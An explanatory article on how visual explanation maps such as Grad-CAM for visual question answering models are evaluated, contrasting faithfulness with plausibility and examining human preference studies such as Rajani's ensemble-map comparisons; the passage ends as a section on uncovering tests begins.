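# Testing visual explanation maps for visual question answering: uncovering tests and human preference judgements

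## Explanation maps for visual question answering and the questions one can ask of them

Visual question answering (VQA) is the task of answering a natural-language question about an image. For example, given a photograph of a street corner and the question "What color is the fire hydrant?", a system might answer "red". *VQA* (Agrawal, Lu and colleagues, 2015) proposed the free-form, open-ended version of the task and introduced a dataset of 204,721 photographs and 614,163 questions written by crowd workers, with answers from ten other workers to each question. A system's answer earns full marks if at least three of the ten workers gave the same answer. Nearly nine in ten of the human answers are a single word, which makes scoring easy, but a one-word answer reveals almost nothing about how a system arrived at it.

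An explanation map is meant to fill that gap. It is a heatmap over the image, meant to show how much each region contributed to the model's answer. Saliency maps and attention maps are both examples. For the hydrant question, one would hope to see a bright patch on the hydrant and darkness elsewhere.

Even if that is what appears, the system may not be working as it should. Whether the bright region would justify the answer to a person is a separate question from whether the model used that region to reach the answer. A map can do well on one and badly on the other, but people often mistake evidence about one for evidence about the other.

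### What the question alone gives away

The language prior is what a person or a model can guess from the question alone. Many people would guess "red" for the hydrant without seeing it. Agrawal and colleagues use a question about hydrants as an example of one that common sense can sometimes answer without the picture, and they point out that a model can answer "yellow" to "What color is the banana?" without an image.

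This prior is strong in the 2015 dataset. "Yes" makes up 58.83% of the answers to yes/no questions about photographs, and "2" 26.04% of the numerical answers. According to *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023), "tennis" is the right answer to 41% of the questions that begin "What sport is". People who see only the question answer a fair share correctly, and so do models trained without images.

A second version of the dataset, released in 2017, was meant to weaken the prior. Its makers collected complementary images so that each question has two similar images with different answers, and a fixed guess can be right for only one of them. The survey *Visual question answering* (2025) puts the new version at about 200,000 images and 1.1 million question-answer pairs. A model can still guess on this version, but its guesses will be right less often.

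The prior is a problem for explanation maps because a map covers only the image. When an answer comes from the wording of the question, no region of the image should be highlighted.

### From a list of answers to a written sentence

Most VQA systems of 2015 to 2018 treated the task as classification. In the best model of Agrawal and colleagues, a convolutional network (a stack of learned image filters) turns the picture into a vector of 4,096 numbers, and a recurrent network, which processes the question word by word, produces a second vector. The model converts each vector to 1,024 numbers, multiplies the two element by element and passes the product through further layers, which score each of the 1,000 most common answers in the training data. It then outputs the answer with the highest score. The model cannot produce any answer outside those 1,000, which cover 82.67% of the answers that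 people gave. A later system, MCB, chose among 3,000 answers, according to *Explainable Improved Ensembling for Natural Language and Vision* (Rajani, 2018).

This design suits explanation maps well. The answer "red" corresponds to a single number, so one can ask which parts of the image raised that number. One can ask the same about "yellow", even when the model did not choose it.

Today's vision-language models have no such list. Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues (2026), in *DEX-AR*, describe the usual arrangement. An image encoder turns the picture into a set of vectors, the visual tokens, which correspond to cells of a grid over the image. These join the tokens of the question (words or pieces of words) in one long sequence, and a large language model continues the sequence one token at a time. For an image $I$ and a question $Q$, the model draws the answer's token number $t$ from

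$$P(a_t \mid a_1, \dots, a_{t-1};\, I, Q),$$

so that every token depends on the picture, on the question and on whatever the model has already written.

One must choose which of these tokens the map should explain, because some may depend little on the picture. In *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?*, Xing, Kuo and colleagues (2025) asked LLaVA-1.5, an openly available model, who had painted a certain picture, and it replied with a full sentence that named Leonardo da Vinci. They then blurred the image completely and computed how probable the same sentence now was. Only a few tokens depended much on the picture. Words such as "was" and "by" were almost as probable as before, because grammar supplies them. So were the later fragments of the painter's name, because they follow from the first fragment.

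To keep only those few, they take each token's log-probability with the real image and subtract its log-probability with the blurred one. They select the tokens for which the difference exceeds a threshold, leaving out the first token of the reply, and add up their log-probabilities. Older map methods can use this sum in place of the score for "red" in the older systems. Bousselham and colleagues instead make one map per token and combine the maps, giving more weight to tokens that respond more strongly to the picture than to the text. In a sentence about a young woman in a floral dress, "woman", "floral" and "dress" should get much more weight than "the" and "is".

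Both methods thus set aside the parts of the answer that came from language. This is reasonable for drawing a map, but it means the finished map does not measure how much of the answer came from the picture.

### Three ways to make a map

The map that takes the least computation shows attention weights. For each input, an attention layer computes a weight for every image region and uses these weights to sum the regions' vectors. The map overlays the weights on the image. They do not necessarily show what the answer depended on. A weight gives the share of a region's vector that enters the sum, but the region's effect on the answer also depends on what the vector contains and what later layers do with it. For example, if region A has a weight of 0.9 and region B a weight of 0.1, and the later layers respond only to a feature whose value is 0 in A and 5 in B, then A contributes 0.9 × 0 = 0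 and B contributes 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. The whole effect therefore comes from B, which is nearly dark on the map.

Real models have many layers, each with several parallel sets of weights, and some of these sets deal mostly with text. By the later layers, the vector at one position usually also contains information from other positions. Bousselham and colleagues cite two 2019 studies to support the view that attention weights alone may not reliably indicate importance. Their method instead computes how much a token's score would change if an attention weight changed.

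A rate of change of this kind is a gradient, and gradients are the basis of the second family of maps. Its best-known member is Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues introduced in *Grad-CAM* (2016). The method starts from the last convolutional layer of the network, whose output is a stack of feature maps. Each feature map is a small grid that records where in the image one learned feature is present. Write $A^k_{ij}$ for the value of feature map $k$ in grid cell $(i,j)$, and $y^c$ for the score of answer $c$ before the network converts its scores into probabilities. Grad-CAM first computes the gradient of the score with respect to every cell and averages it over the $Z$ cells of each feature map:

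$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}.$$

The result is one weight per feature map, which measures how strongly the score for $c$ would rise, on average over the grid, if feature $k$ became a little stronger. In effect, the weights replace everything the network does after this layer with a linear approximation.

Grad-CAM then adds up the feature maps with these weights and sets every negative total to zero, an operation with the name ReLU:

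$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k\right).$$

In an example with invented numbers, a hydrant has a yellow cap and a red body, and the grid has only three cells, one each for the cap, body and pavement. One feature responds to red paint and has the values 0, 4 and 0 in these cells. Another responds to yellow paint and has the values 3, 1 and 0. For the answer "red", the averaged gradients are 0.5 for the red feature and −0.5 for the yellow one. The weighted sums are then −1.5 for the cap, 1.5 for the body and 0 for the pavement, so only the body is bright after the ReLU. If the signs of the weights are swapped for the answer "yellow", only the cap is bright.

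Selvaraju and colleagues saw much the same with a real VQA model and a real hydrant. The map for "red" lay on the red lower part and the map for "yellow" on the cap, while the map for "yellow and red" covered the whole hydrant. Each Grad-CAM map is therefore computed for one answer, which need not be the one the model gave. Grad-CAM applies the ReLU because a negative total probably marks evidence for some other answer. Without it, the maps sometimes covered more than the object in question and located it less well.

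Grad-CAM maps are coarse because they are the same size as the feature maps, which is 14 by 14 cells in the paper's networks. The method uses the last convolutional layer because features there correspond to meaningful things such as parts of objects, and later layers no longer keep track of position. Interpolation enlarges the map to fit over the photograph. This enlargement produces the soft edges of the colored blobs, so the edges should not be read as fine detail about the model.

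The averaging in the formula's first step also discards all information about where the gradient was large, so the position of a bright spot depends only on where the feature maps show a feature to be present. Even if grass counts in favor of an answer only when it is at the bottom of the picture, Grad-CAM highlights grass anywhere in the picture.

The third approach is to change the image and measure how the answer's score changes. The simplest form, occlusion, covers one patch at a time, runs the model again and records how far the score falls. This measures each patch's effect on the output directly and needs no access to the network's internals. However, it requires one run of the model for every patch, whereas Grad-CAM needs a single forward pass and part of a backward pass. Xing and colleagues use a more elaborate variant, which searches for a small mask such that the score drops sharply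 when the masked region is removed and recovers when only that region is restored.

Selvaraju and colleagues compared gradient-based maps with occlusion maps, which they treated as the reference, on 2,510 photographs in a classification task, not in VQA. They used rank correlation, which is 1 when two maps put the regions in the same order of importance and 0 when the orders are unrelated. Grad-CAM reached 0.254, and three earlier methods reached between 0.168 and 0.220. They concluded that Grad-CAM is more faithful to the model than the existing methods. The figures fit that ranking, but 0.254 is still low. Part of the gap is expected, because the slope of a score at the actual image and the effect of wiping out a whole patch are different quantities. Even so, two reasonable maps of the same decision by the same network put the regions in quite different orders, so anyone who reads either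 map as "where the model looked" is assuming a lot without evidence.

Software also usually rescales a map before displaying it. Bousselham and colleagues stretch each map so that its lowest value becomes 0 and its highest 1. Rajani removes values below a threshold and rescales the rest to the same range. The hottest spot then looks equally hot whether the answer depended heavily on the image or barely at all. A model that would call any banana yellow from the question alone can still produce a map with a bright spot, quite possibly on the banana.

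### The cow and the grass

An invented example helps distinguish the properties of a map. A photograph shows a cow in a green field. The question is "What animal is this?", and the model correctly answers "cow". However, nearly all the cows in its training pictures stood on grass, and the model has learned to answer "cow" when a picture contains grass. Painting out the cow and leaving the field doesn't change the answer, but moving the cow to a beach changes it to "dog".

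A map is faithful to the extent that it shows the regions the model's answer depended on, and plausible to the extent that it looks to people like good evidence for the answer. If the answer depended on the grass rather than the cow, a map that highlights the grass is faithful but implausible. Most people who saw it beside a map that highlights the cow would prefer the second map, which is plausible but unfaithful.

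Rodis, Sardianos and colleagues (2023) draw a related distinction in *Multimodal Explainable Artificial Intelligence* between introspective explanations, which concern the model's internal logic, and justifications, which interpret its predictions in a form that suits people. This distinction classifies explanations by their aim, whereas faithfulness and plausibility describe how well an explanation succeeds. Any map can therefore be judged on both, whatever its intended purpose.

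In the invented case we know what the model does, but in practice we have only the map. An implausible map could mean that the model relied on strange evidence or that the map misrepresents the model. A plausible map is ambiguous in the same way, though fewer people question it. Xing and colleagues sorted 100 examples by whether the answer was right and whether the highlighted region agreed with human intuition. They found every combination, including right answers with maps that highlighted an irrelevant part of the picture, which they take as a sign of poor visual grounding. That interpretation is justified only to the extent that the maps are faithful, and someone's impression of whether a region makes sense cannot establish this.

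Evidence from outside an explanation map can help confirm what the map suggests. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses, using 250 pictures of each from an image search engine. It did well on other pictures from the same source but reached only 82% accuracy in a separate test. The Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles, which suggested that the network was sorting people by gender. Its errors were consistent with this, since it had labeled several female doctors as nurses and several male nurses as doctors. The training data were skewed in the same way, with men making up 78% of the doctors and women 93% of the nurses. After the researchers added female doctors and male nurses, without enlarging either class, the retrained network reached 90% on a more balanced test set. The pattern of errors and the retraining result make the gender explanation credible.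 If the maps had highlighted stethoscopes and white coats instead, the researchers might not have looked for a bias.

A region can also be sufficient or necessary for an answer. It is sufficient for a person or a model if they can reach the answer from that region alone. A person who sees only the cow will answer "cow", but the model will not. The grass alone is sufficient for the model, while a person who sees only the grass can only guess. A region is necessary if hiding it makes the model lose its answer or its confidence in that answer. Here the grass is necessary and the cow is not.

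A region that is sufficient for the model's answer is often not necessary for it. Suppose a second, sounder model recognizes cows by their shape and is given a picture of two cows. Either cow is enough for the answer "cow", so neither is necessary, and covering one may leave the score unchanged. An occlusion map made by covering one small patch at a time could then come out nearly blank even though the model used both cows. If the question is instead "How many cows are there?", each cow is necessary for the answer "two" but not sufficient by itself.

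The language prior complicates both sufficiency and necessity. If a model answers "green" to "What color is the grass?" from the question alone, it will give that answer whatever part of the picture it receives. Every region then counts as sufficient, even a patch of sky, and no region is necessary. People can guess too, so a person's correct answer from a fragment of the picture is evidence that the fragment helped only if the same person would have failed without it.

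Whether a person can answer the question from the highlighted region alone bears on whether that region would justify the answer. For evidence on whether the model used the region, experimenters can test whether the region is sufficient and necessary for the model's answer. The main tests of explanation maps differ in who answers, what the experimenter shows them and what the experimenter records.

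| Test | Who answers | What is shown | What is recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison test | People | The question, the model's answer and two maps side by side | Which map they choose as better support for the answer |
| Uncovering test | People | The question and a growing part of the image, highest-weighted regions first | Their answer, and the first step at which they could give it |
| Answering without the evidence | People | The question, without the highlighted part of the image or without any image | How often they are still right |
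| Comparison with human attention | People | The question and a blurred image, parts of which they can sharpen | How well the regions they sharpen match the model's map |
| Deletion | The model | The image, minus more and more of its highest-weighted pixels | How fast the answer's score falls |
| Insertion | The model | A baseline image (blurred, blank or noisy), plus more and more of the highest-weighted pixels | How fast the answer's score rises |
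| Predicting the model | People | The image and question, with or without a map | How often they foresee what the model will do |

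## Asking people which of two maps better supports the answer

In the comparison test, people see two explanation maps of the same photograph side by side and choose the one that better supports the answer. Rajani and Mooney (2017), in *Ensembling Visual Explanations for VQA*, combined three VQA models into one system, an ensemble, and merged the models' maps into a single map to explain the ensemble's answers. They used the test to find out whether people preferred this ensemble map to the map of a single model. A larger version of the study appeared in their book chapter *Ensembling Visual Explanations* (2018) and in Rajani's thesis from the same year, which gives the most detail.

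### Merging three maps into one

The three models combine the image and the question differently. Rajani uses the name LSTM, after the type of recurrent network, for the model of Agrawal and colleagues described earlier. HieCoAtt computes attention weights for the words of the question as well as for the regions of the image. MCB combines an image vector and a question vector using a compressed form of their outer product, so that every element of one can interact with every element of the other. The models' accuracies on the standard test questions are 58.20% for LSTM, 61.80% for HieCoAtt and 62.56% for MCB.

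Rajani made a Grad-CAM map for each model and found the maps fairly noisy. Models that gave the same answer often highlighted quite different regions, and some pairs of maps were even negatively correlated. Averaging is a natural remedy for noise, and her simpler method does little more than that. Let $K$ be the set of models that gave the same answer as the ensemble, and let $H^k_{ij}$ be the value of model $k$'s map in grid cell $(i,j)$. The weighted average is

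$$E_{ij} = \frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{k\in K} w_k H^k_{ij}, \qquad \sum_{k\in K} w_k = 1,$$

where $E$ is the ensemble map, $|K|$ is the number of models in $K$, and the weight $w_k$ is proportional to model $k$'s accuracy on validation questions. Values below a threshold $t$ become 0, and a final rescaling stretches the remaining values to the range from 0 to 1. A model that gave a different answer from the ensemble plays no part.

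The penalized weighted average uses the dissenting models as well. It assumes that a model with a different answer was highlighting irrelevant parts of the image, and it subtracts that model's map. If $M$ is the set of dissenting models, then

$$E_{ij} = \frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{k\in K}\sum_{m\in M}\left(w_k H^k_{ij} - w_m H^m_{ij}\right), \qquad \sum_{k\in K} w_k + \sum_{m\in M} w_m = 1,$$

again with a threshold and a rescaling.

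For an invented example, take a photograph of a hydrant and divide it into a 2 by 2 grid. The cells contain the hydrant's cap, some sky, the hydrant's red body and the pavement. MCB and HieCoAtt answer "red", and so does the ensemble, but LSTM answers "white". Let the weights be 0.4 for MCB, 0.4 for HieCoAtt and 0.2 for LSTM. The weighted average leaves LSTM out, so there the other two weights become 0.5 each. Before any threshold, the formulas give these values:

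| Cell | MCB | HieCoAtt | LSTM | Weighted average | Penalized weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap (top left) | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Sky (top right) | 0.1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.025 | −0.08 |
| Body (bottom left) | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| Pavement (bottom right) | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.35 | 0.08 |

For the pavement, the weighted average is (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8) / 2 = 0.35, a little below the value for the body. The penalized version subtracts 0.2 × 1.0 from each of the two agreeing models' terms, giving (0.24 − 0.2 + 0.32 − 0.2) / 2 = 0.08. With a threshold of 0.2, the weighted average leaves both the body and the pavement bright, while the penalized version leaves only the body bright.

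Whether the cap stays visible depends on how one reads the threshold condition. The thesis sets a cell to 0 unless $w_k H^k_{ij} \ge t$, but it prints this condition outside the sum, where $k$ does not refer to any particular model. If the condition applies to each model's term before adding, MCB's term for the cap, 0.25, is kept and the cap stays faintly lit. If it applies to the finished average, the cap's value of 0.15 is too low and the cap goes dark. The workshop paper prints a different condition, which compares the threshold with the map's value before weighting. Because of this ambiguity, nobody can reproduce the maps exactly from the formulas. It may not have affected the results much, since Rajani and Mooney tried thresholding both before and after averaging and say that both worked well.

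The assumption behind the subtraction is easy to doubt, because a model can look at the right object and still misread it. Rajani shows a photograph of a tennis player that fits the assumption. The two models that answered "tennis" had maps that supported the answer, while LSTM, which answered "baseball", had a map that highlighted the player's foot and the ground. But if LSTM had called the hydrant white because it misjudged the color of the body, its map might have had the value 1.0 there. The penalized value for the body would then have fallen from 0.36 to 0.16, and the method would have dimmed the region that supports the answer "red".

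A third option is to generate Grad-CAM maps for the ensemble's answer from the models that predicted a different answer, and include those maps in the average. Rajani tried this, and it performed consistently worse than the penalized version.

### Tuning the maps to human taste

The workshop paper used a threshold of 0.25 throughout. For the later study, crowd workers chose the threshold. They saw 50 validation examples, each with its map at thresholds of 0.1, 0.15, 0.2 and 0.25, and picked the version that highlighted the right amount of the appropriate regions for answering the question. They could also say that the highlighted regions were not appropriate. The best threshold was 0.2 for every map except HieCoAtt's, for which it was 0.15. According to Rajani, the separate thresholds improved the results.

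She openly says that she optimized the maps for human judgment, the measure that would later evaluate them. The comparison between ensemble maps and single maps is still fair, since both kinds went through the same tuning and the final test used other images. However, the tuning also pushes every map toward plausibility. If a model's answer depended partly on a faint patch of background, workers who found the patch distracting would vote for a threshold that removes it, and the procedure would not detect the loss.

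### The part of the ensemble that has no map

An ensemble map should explain the ensemble's answer, which a classifier chooses from the answers of three models. Rajani and Mooney (2018), in *Stacking With Auxiliary Features for Visual Question Answering*, list the classifier's inputs for each candidate answer: the models' confidence in it, the question type and expected answer type, the words of the question, 4,096 numbers that summarize the image, and a measure of how well each pair of Grad-CAM maps agrees. The classifier accepts or rejects each candidate. If it accepts several, the ensemble gives the one the classifier is most confident in.

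The ensemble map does not include this computation. Its formulas use only the three maps, the weights and the list of models that agreed, so they don't capture why the classifier agreed with those models. The picture also affects the answer through the 4,096 numbers, and no map shows that influence.

The omission is harmless when all three models agree, because the classifier then has only one answer to choose from. This was the case for about half of the test questions. For the other half, the classifier can decide the answer. The full ensemble reached an accuracy of 67.26%, while simple voting among the same three models reached 60.31%, so the two procedures must give different answers to at least 6.95% of the questions. For those questions, the map leaves out part of the reason for the ensemble's answer.

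Rajani wanted an ensemble map that is faithful to the ensemble's prediction and also supports it. Her way of constructing the map leaves its faithfulness uncertain, and the comparison test addresses how well the map supports the prediction.

### What the judges saw and chose

Crowd workers saw the photograph, the question, the ensemble's answer and two maps. One was the ensemble map and the other came from a single model that gave the same answer. If several models gave that answer, the experimenters picked one at random. The workers chose the picture that "highlights the part of the image that best supports the answer to the question". They could also choose "cannot decide" or, if they thought the ensemble had made a mistake, "wrong answer". The instructions included an example of a good visualization. Three workers judged each item and the majority decided.

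In the 2017 study, with 100 items for each variant of the method, workers preferred the ensemble map 63% of the time and the single model's map 35% of the time. The remaining 2% covers items with no majority and items where the answer was wrong. This share is small, given that each of the three models misses more than a third of the questions under the official scoring. That scoring is strict about wording, so some of those misses may have looked acceptable to the workers. Workers may also have rarely used the "wrong answer" button and chosen the nicer map even when the answer was wrong.

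The 2018 study gives separate figures for each model:

| Ensemble map | Single map from | Ensemble map preferred | Single map preferred | Cannot decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | LSTM | 58% | 36% | 3% |
| Weighted average | HieCoAtt | 62% | 27% | 6% |
| Weighted average | MCB | 52% | 41% | 2% |
| Penalized weighted average | LSTM | 64% | 28% | 3% |
| Penalized weighted average | HieCoAtt | 69% | 26% | 1% |
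| Penalized weighted average | MCB | 61% | 35% | 1% |

In the remaining cases no option had a majority. The six preference figures for the ensemble map average 61%, the number Rajani and Mooney quote in their abstract. The ensemble maps also did better when workers had to answer from the highlighted regions alone.

Rajani reports 88% agreement among the workers. If this is the share of pairs of workers who chose the same option, it is well above the roughly 50% expected by chance, given how often workers chose each option overall. So the workers probably shared an idea of what a supporting region looks like. That idea need not relate to the models, and the ranking of the maps does not follow the models' accuracy. HieCoAtt is more accurate than LSTM, but workers preferred the ensemble map over HieCoAtt's maps by a wider margin than over LSTM's.

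Rajani's significance tests favor the ensemble map in every row except the weighted average against MCB. The strength of that evidence depends on how many items each row contains, which is unclear from the text. It mentions 200 image-question pairs for each way of merging the maps, which could mean 200 pairs in each row or 200 shared among the three rows for each method.

A sign test shows how much this matters. It ignores the undecided cases and asks how surprising the split between the other two options would be if each item were a coin toss. With $a$ votes for one map and $b$ for the other, the statistic is

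$$z = \frac{a-b}{\sqrt{a+b}},$$

and values above 1.96 are significant at the usual 5% level. The following figures are calculated from Rajani's percentages and do not appear in her thesis. In the first row, 58% and 36% of 200 pairs are 116 and 72, so $z = 44/\sqrt{188} \approx 3.2$. With a third as many pairs, the same percentages give about 1.9, just short of significance. All three penalized rows stay above 1.96 even then, while the weighted average against MCB falls short with either number, at about 1.6 or 0.9. The true numbers may also be lower, because Rajani left out the items whose answer most workers considered wrong. The preference for the penalized maps therefore looks solid, and the preference for the plain weighted average depends on the competitor.

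The table alone does not show that people prefer penalized maps to plain ones, because the two were never compared directly and penalized maps exist only for questions on which at least one model disagreed with the ensemble. Rajani's breakdown by the number of agreeing models is more informative. When exactly two models agreed with the ensemble, workers preferred the weighted average to a single map by 62% to 31%, and the penalized version to a single map by 71% to 24%. When all three agreed, only the weighted average was possible, and workers preferred it by 61% to 34%.

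People may prefer the merged maps because these maps mark better evidence, or just because they look cleaner, since averaging and subtraction both remove stray patches. Area may also matter. Rajani discusses an example in which the ensemble map covers a larger region than the LSTM's map, and a larger region is more likely to include the relevant object. The comparison test does not hold area constant, so its percentages cannot distinguish between these explanations.

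Excluding wrong answers makes sense, because no region can support a false answer, but it also narrows the result. The comparison test provides no evidence about maps produced when the model is wrong, which is when a developer looking for errors would most want a good map.

### Other ways of asking for a judgment

The Grad-CAM paper contains two human studies of image classification in which, unlike in the comparison test, the experimenters knew the right response. Both compare Guided Backpropagation, an older gradient method that produces sharp, edge-like pictures, with Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies such a picture by the Grad-CAM map.

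In the first study, Selvaraju and colleagues took photographs that contained objects of exactly two categories, such as a dog and a cat, and made a visualization for each category. They asked 43 crowd workers which of the two categories a visualization depicted. The study covered 90 image-category pairs and four visualization methods, with nine ratings for each image. Workers named the right category 61.23% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM, 44.44% with Guided Backpropagation, and 53.33% with Deconvolution, an older method. The researchers note that Guided Backpropagation produces more pleasing pictures than Deconvolution, so workers asked which picture they liked better might well have chosen the less informative one.

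The right response in that study is determined by how the researchers made the picture. A high score shows that a visualization for "cat" looks different from one for "dog" and points to the correct animal, but not that the network used the cat's ears rather than the cushion the cat was lying on.

The second study asked workers which of two networks seemed more reliable. VGG-16 is a more accurate classifier than AlexNet, with a mean average precision of 79.09 against 69.20 on the dataset used. Selvaraju and colleagues selected images that both networks had classified correctly and showed 54 workers a visualization from each network. Workers answered on a scale from −2 to 2, with positive values favoring VGG-16. The average was 1.00 with Guided Backpropagation and 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM, so workers favored the more accurate network even though both had made the same correct prediction.

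This is better evidence than a preference because accuracy can be checked. Visualizations that had no connection to the networks could not have led workers to the better one. But there were only two networks, and they differ in depth and design as well as accuracy. A deeper network may produce neater pictures, and people may mistake neatness for reliability. Ruling this out would require pairs of networks with the same design but different accuracy. Selvaraju and colleagues tested faithfulness separately from these studies, using the occlusion maps described earlier.

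Later papers on classification maps were less careful about what a preference shows. *Grad-CAM++* (2017) presents a variant of Grad-CAM and a study with 13 participants and 250 images. The participants knew the class of each image and chose the map that best described the object, without knowing which method had produced it. Grad-CAM++ scored 109.69 and Grad-CAM 56.08, and the methods were about equal in 33.69% of cases. These figures add up to the 250 images, so participants preferred the new maps for about 44% of them and the old ones for 22%. The paper takes the result as evidence that the new maps invoke greater trust in the model. But both maps for each image came from the same VGG-16 network, which was equally trustworthy whichever map was shown, and participants had judged only how well the maps described the object. *SS-CAM* (2020) draws a similar conclusion about trust from the choices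 of 10 people among six maps.

People can also rate a map instead of choosing between two. Wu and Mooney (2018), in *Faithful Multimodal Explanation for Visual Question Answering*, built a VQA system that writes a short textual explanation and links its nouns to objects in the image. For a question about the sport in a picture, it might write that a man is riding a wave on a surfboard and highlight the man and the board. For 1,000 correctly answered questions, crowd workers rated how well the highlighted regions supported the answer, using a five-point scale from "very supportive" to "completely unsupportive". About 70% of the ratings were positive. Ratings of how well the regions matched the linked words were about the same.

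A rating measures how good a map is in itself, which a choice between two maps does not, because the preferred map may only have been better than a poor one. But 70% is hard to interpret without a reference point, and Wu and Mooney did not collect ratings for a simple alternative, such as highlighting the largest object in every picture. The question is often about the largest object, so such a map might also get many positive ratings.

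Wu and Mooney state that an explanation should reflect what the system did and not merely convince people, so they tested faithfulness separately. In one test, they used LIME to find the objects that influenced the answer. LIME hides random subsets of the objects, records how the answer's score changes, and fits a simple linear model to the results. The researchers then measured how similar these influential objects were to the ones their explanations had highlighted. With LIME's top two objects, the similarity was 0.705 for their full system and 0.601 for a version trained on randomly chosen human explanations, with no selection for faithfulness. In a second test, they compared the Grad-CAM maps for the answer and the textual explanation. The similarity rose from 0.38 with random training explanations to 0.56 for the full system. This second increase is less impressive because training had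 directly rewarded the similarity of those two maps.

Unlike these tests, the ratings do not involve the model. They show that the highlighted objects usually looked relevant to the answer. Wu and Mooney say the ratings show good connections between the explanations and the VQA process, but the workers had no access to that process.

### From preferred to used

Judges in a comparison test base their choice on the photograph, the question, the answer and the two maps, so their preference for one map does not show that it better explains how the model reached its answer. Suppose a different model gave the same answer for an entirely different reason, and the judges saw the same two maps. They would have no grounds for choosing differently, although a map that was faithful to the first model might be quite wrong about the second.

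A map made without any information about the model could win this comparison. Imagine 100 photographs of animals for which a model names the animal correctly. In 70 of them the answer depended on the animal, and in 30 it depended on the background. Map F is perfectly faithful to the model. Map D comes from an object detector that highlights whatever animal the answer names, without consulting the model. In the first 70 photographs the two maps are the same, so judges cannot choose between them. In the other 30, F highlights grass or water, D highlights the animal, and nearly everyone chooses D. Judges therefore prefer D in all 30 photographs where the maps differ, even though D is wrong about the model in every one of them.

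Something similar may have happened in Rajani's data. When only one model agreed with the ensemble, the penalized map was that model's Grad-CAM map minus the maps of the two dissenting models. Workers preferred it to the model's original map by 59% to 36%. The subtraction depended entirely on what the other models had highlighted for other answers. It may have removed noise that Grad-CAM had added, or regions that the model really used, and the workers could not know which. The penalized map is supposed to explain the ensemble and not the single model, but the ensemble gave this answer because the combining classifier chose it, and neither map shows the classifier's reasons.

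A preference can carry some information about the model if other evidence supports it. Suppose deletion tests had shown that a model nearly always relies on the object named in its answer. A map that highlights an empty patch of sky would then probably be a bad map, and judges who reject it would usually be right about the model. But that conclusion rests mainly on the deletion tests. Without them, the judges' choice reflects where people would look for evidence, and we have to assume that the model relies on the same regions. That assumption is doubtful for VQA models because they can answer many questions from the wording alone.

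Rajani raises the problem herself at the end of the thesis. She writes that a good test of two ways of explaining the same model should favor the one that shows what the model is doing, but the comparison test might favor the one "that makes the model look better". She also suggests looking for a correlation between the maps people rate highly and the maps that help the combining classifier. Such a correlation would at least connect human preference to something outside human judgment.

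The thesis defines a good test of an explanation as one that shows how well the explanation supports the system's decision, and the question put to workers closely matches that definition. It would therefore be unfair to fault the comparison test for not measuring faithfulness. Someone checking the answer "red" needs to find the hydrant quickly, and a map that highlights it helps however the model reached its answer. The test also doesn't need the human-drawn reference maps that most earlier evaluations relied on. Human expectations still enter through the judges and the example of a good visualization in their instructions, but nobody has to draw the correct region for thousands of images. Because the test doesn't measure faithfulness, the 61% doesn't show that ensemble maps reveal more about how the system works.

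### Preference studies of 2025 and 2026

If people's approval tracked faithfulness, approval ratings and faithfulness measures should favor the same maps. *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) collected both for one image classifier. Each of the 166 participants, graduates in information or communication technology, saw only one kind of map, either Grad-CAM, Guided Backpropagation or LIME. After 12 rounds of using the maps to judge the classifier, they rated their satisfaction with the maps and their trust in the maps and the classifier.

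Ratings of satisfaction and trust did not differ significantly between the groups. On a five-point scale, satisfaction was 3.98 for Grad-CAM, and the other two methods were within about 0.1 of it. The confidence intervals are consistent with a difference of at most about a third of a point. The computed scores did differ. Guided Backpropagation had the best value on four of seven measures, including two of the three for faithfulness. On deletion, where lower is better, it scored 0.069 and the other two about 0.127. Grad-CAM was best on insertion. Although Guided Backpropagation led on most measures, participants who had seen Grad-CAM maps made the most accurate estimates of how often the classifier was right.

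Kares and colleagues note that an earlier study, in which people ranked the methods directly, found a preference for Grad-CAM over LIME. They suspect that their own results differ because the two studies used different measures. This seems plausible, and it matters for the comparison test. When people see two maps side by side, they tend to notice small differences in neatness or extent and choose between the maps on that basis. People who see only one kind of map may be equally satisfied with either. A preference of 61% to 32% is therefore weak evidence of how much better the preferred map would be for someone who never sees the other one.

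Newer studies still ask for preferences, often with wording that doesn't separate how plausible a map looks from how accurately it reflects the model. In *MorphoSHAP* (2026), 43 participants saw an image with its correct class label and chose the heatmap that gave the "clearest and most accurate explanation". The instructions told them to favor maps that had helped them understand the class and that picked out the relevant pixels without being too broad. The instruction about breadth is an improvement because it discourages people from choosing a map just because it covers everything. But "accurate" here means accurate about the object, since participants who see only the image and its label cannot judge whether a map is accurate about the network.

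*Towards Self-Explainable Document Visual Question Answering with Chain-of-Explanation Predictions* (2026) applies VQA to documents, where the answer is usually text on the page. Participants rated their agreement with a list of statements. One was that the heatmap matched where they would look themselves, which directly measures plausibility. Another was that the heatmap helped explain why the model predicted a certain location for the answer. Participants can truthfully report that it helped even if the explanation they arrived at is wrong. The list also included a statement that the highlighted text sometimes failed to support the answer, so people could criticize the maps as well as praise them.

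*Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) gives more direct evidence on how plausibility and faithfulness relate. It changes the models rather than relying on a choice between finished maps. It trains image classifiers with several methods that steer the network's explanations toward the intended evidence, in a setting with a known shortcut comparable to the grass behind the cow. It then scores the explanations for plausibility and, by perturbing the images, for fidelity, its term for faithfulness. Two of the methods improved fidelity for gradient-based maps, but less consistently than they improved plausibility. Another made the network more robust when the shortcut changed and made it favor the foreground, but fidelity fell. The authors conclude that fidelity cannot be inferred from plausibility, nor plausibility from fidelity, since a map with high fidelity may be a good description of a network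 that relies on the wrong evidence.

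## Uncovering an image step by step until people can answer

In a comparison test, people choose the map that looks more helpful, but they can be wrong about what would help them. *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder* (Müller, Thoß and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2019 experiment in which one group of people ranked the 50 segments of a photograph by their relevance for classifying it. A second group, shown the segments one after another, needed fewer of them to find the right class when the order came from a network's explanation map than when it came from the first group. The first group had given most weight to the main object and little to its surroundings, which people rely on heavily to recognize a scene.

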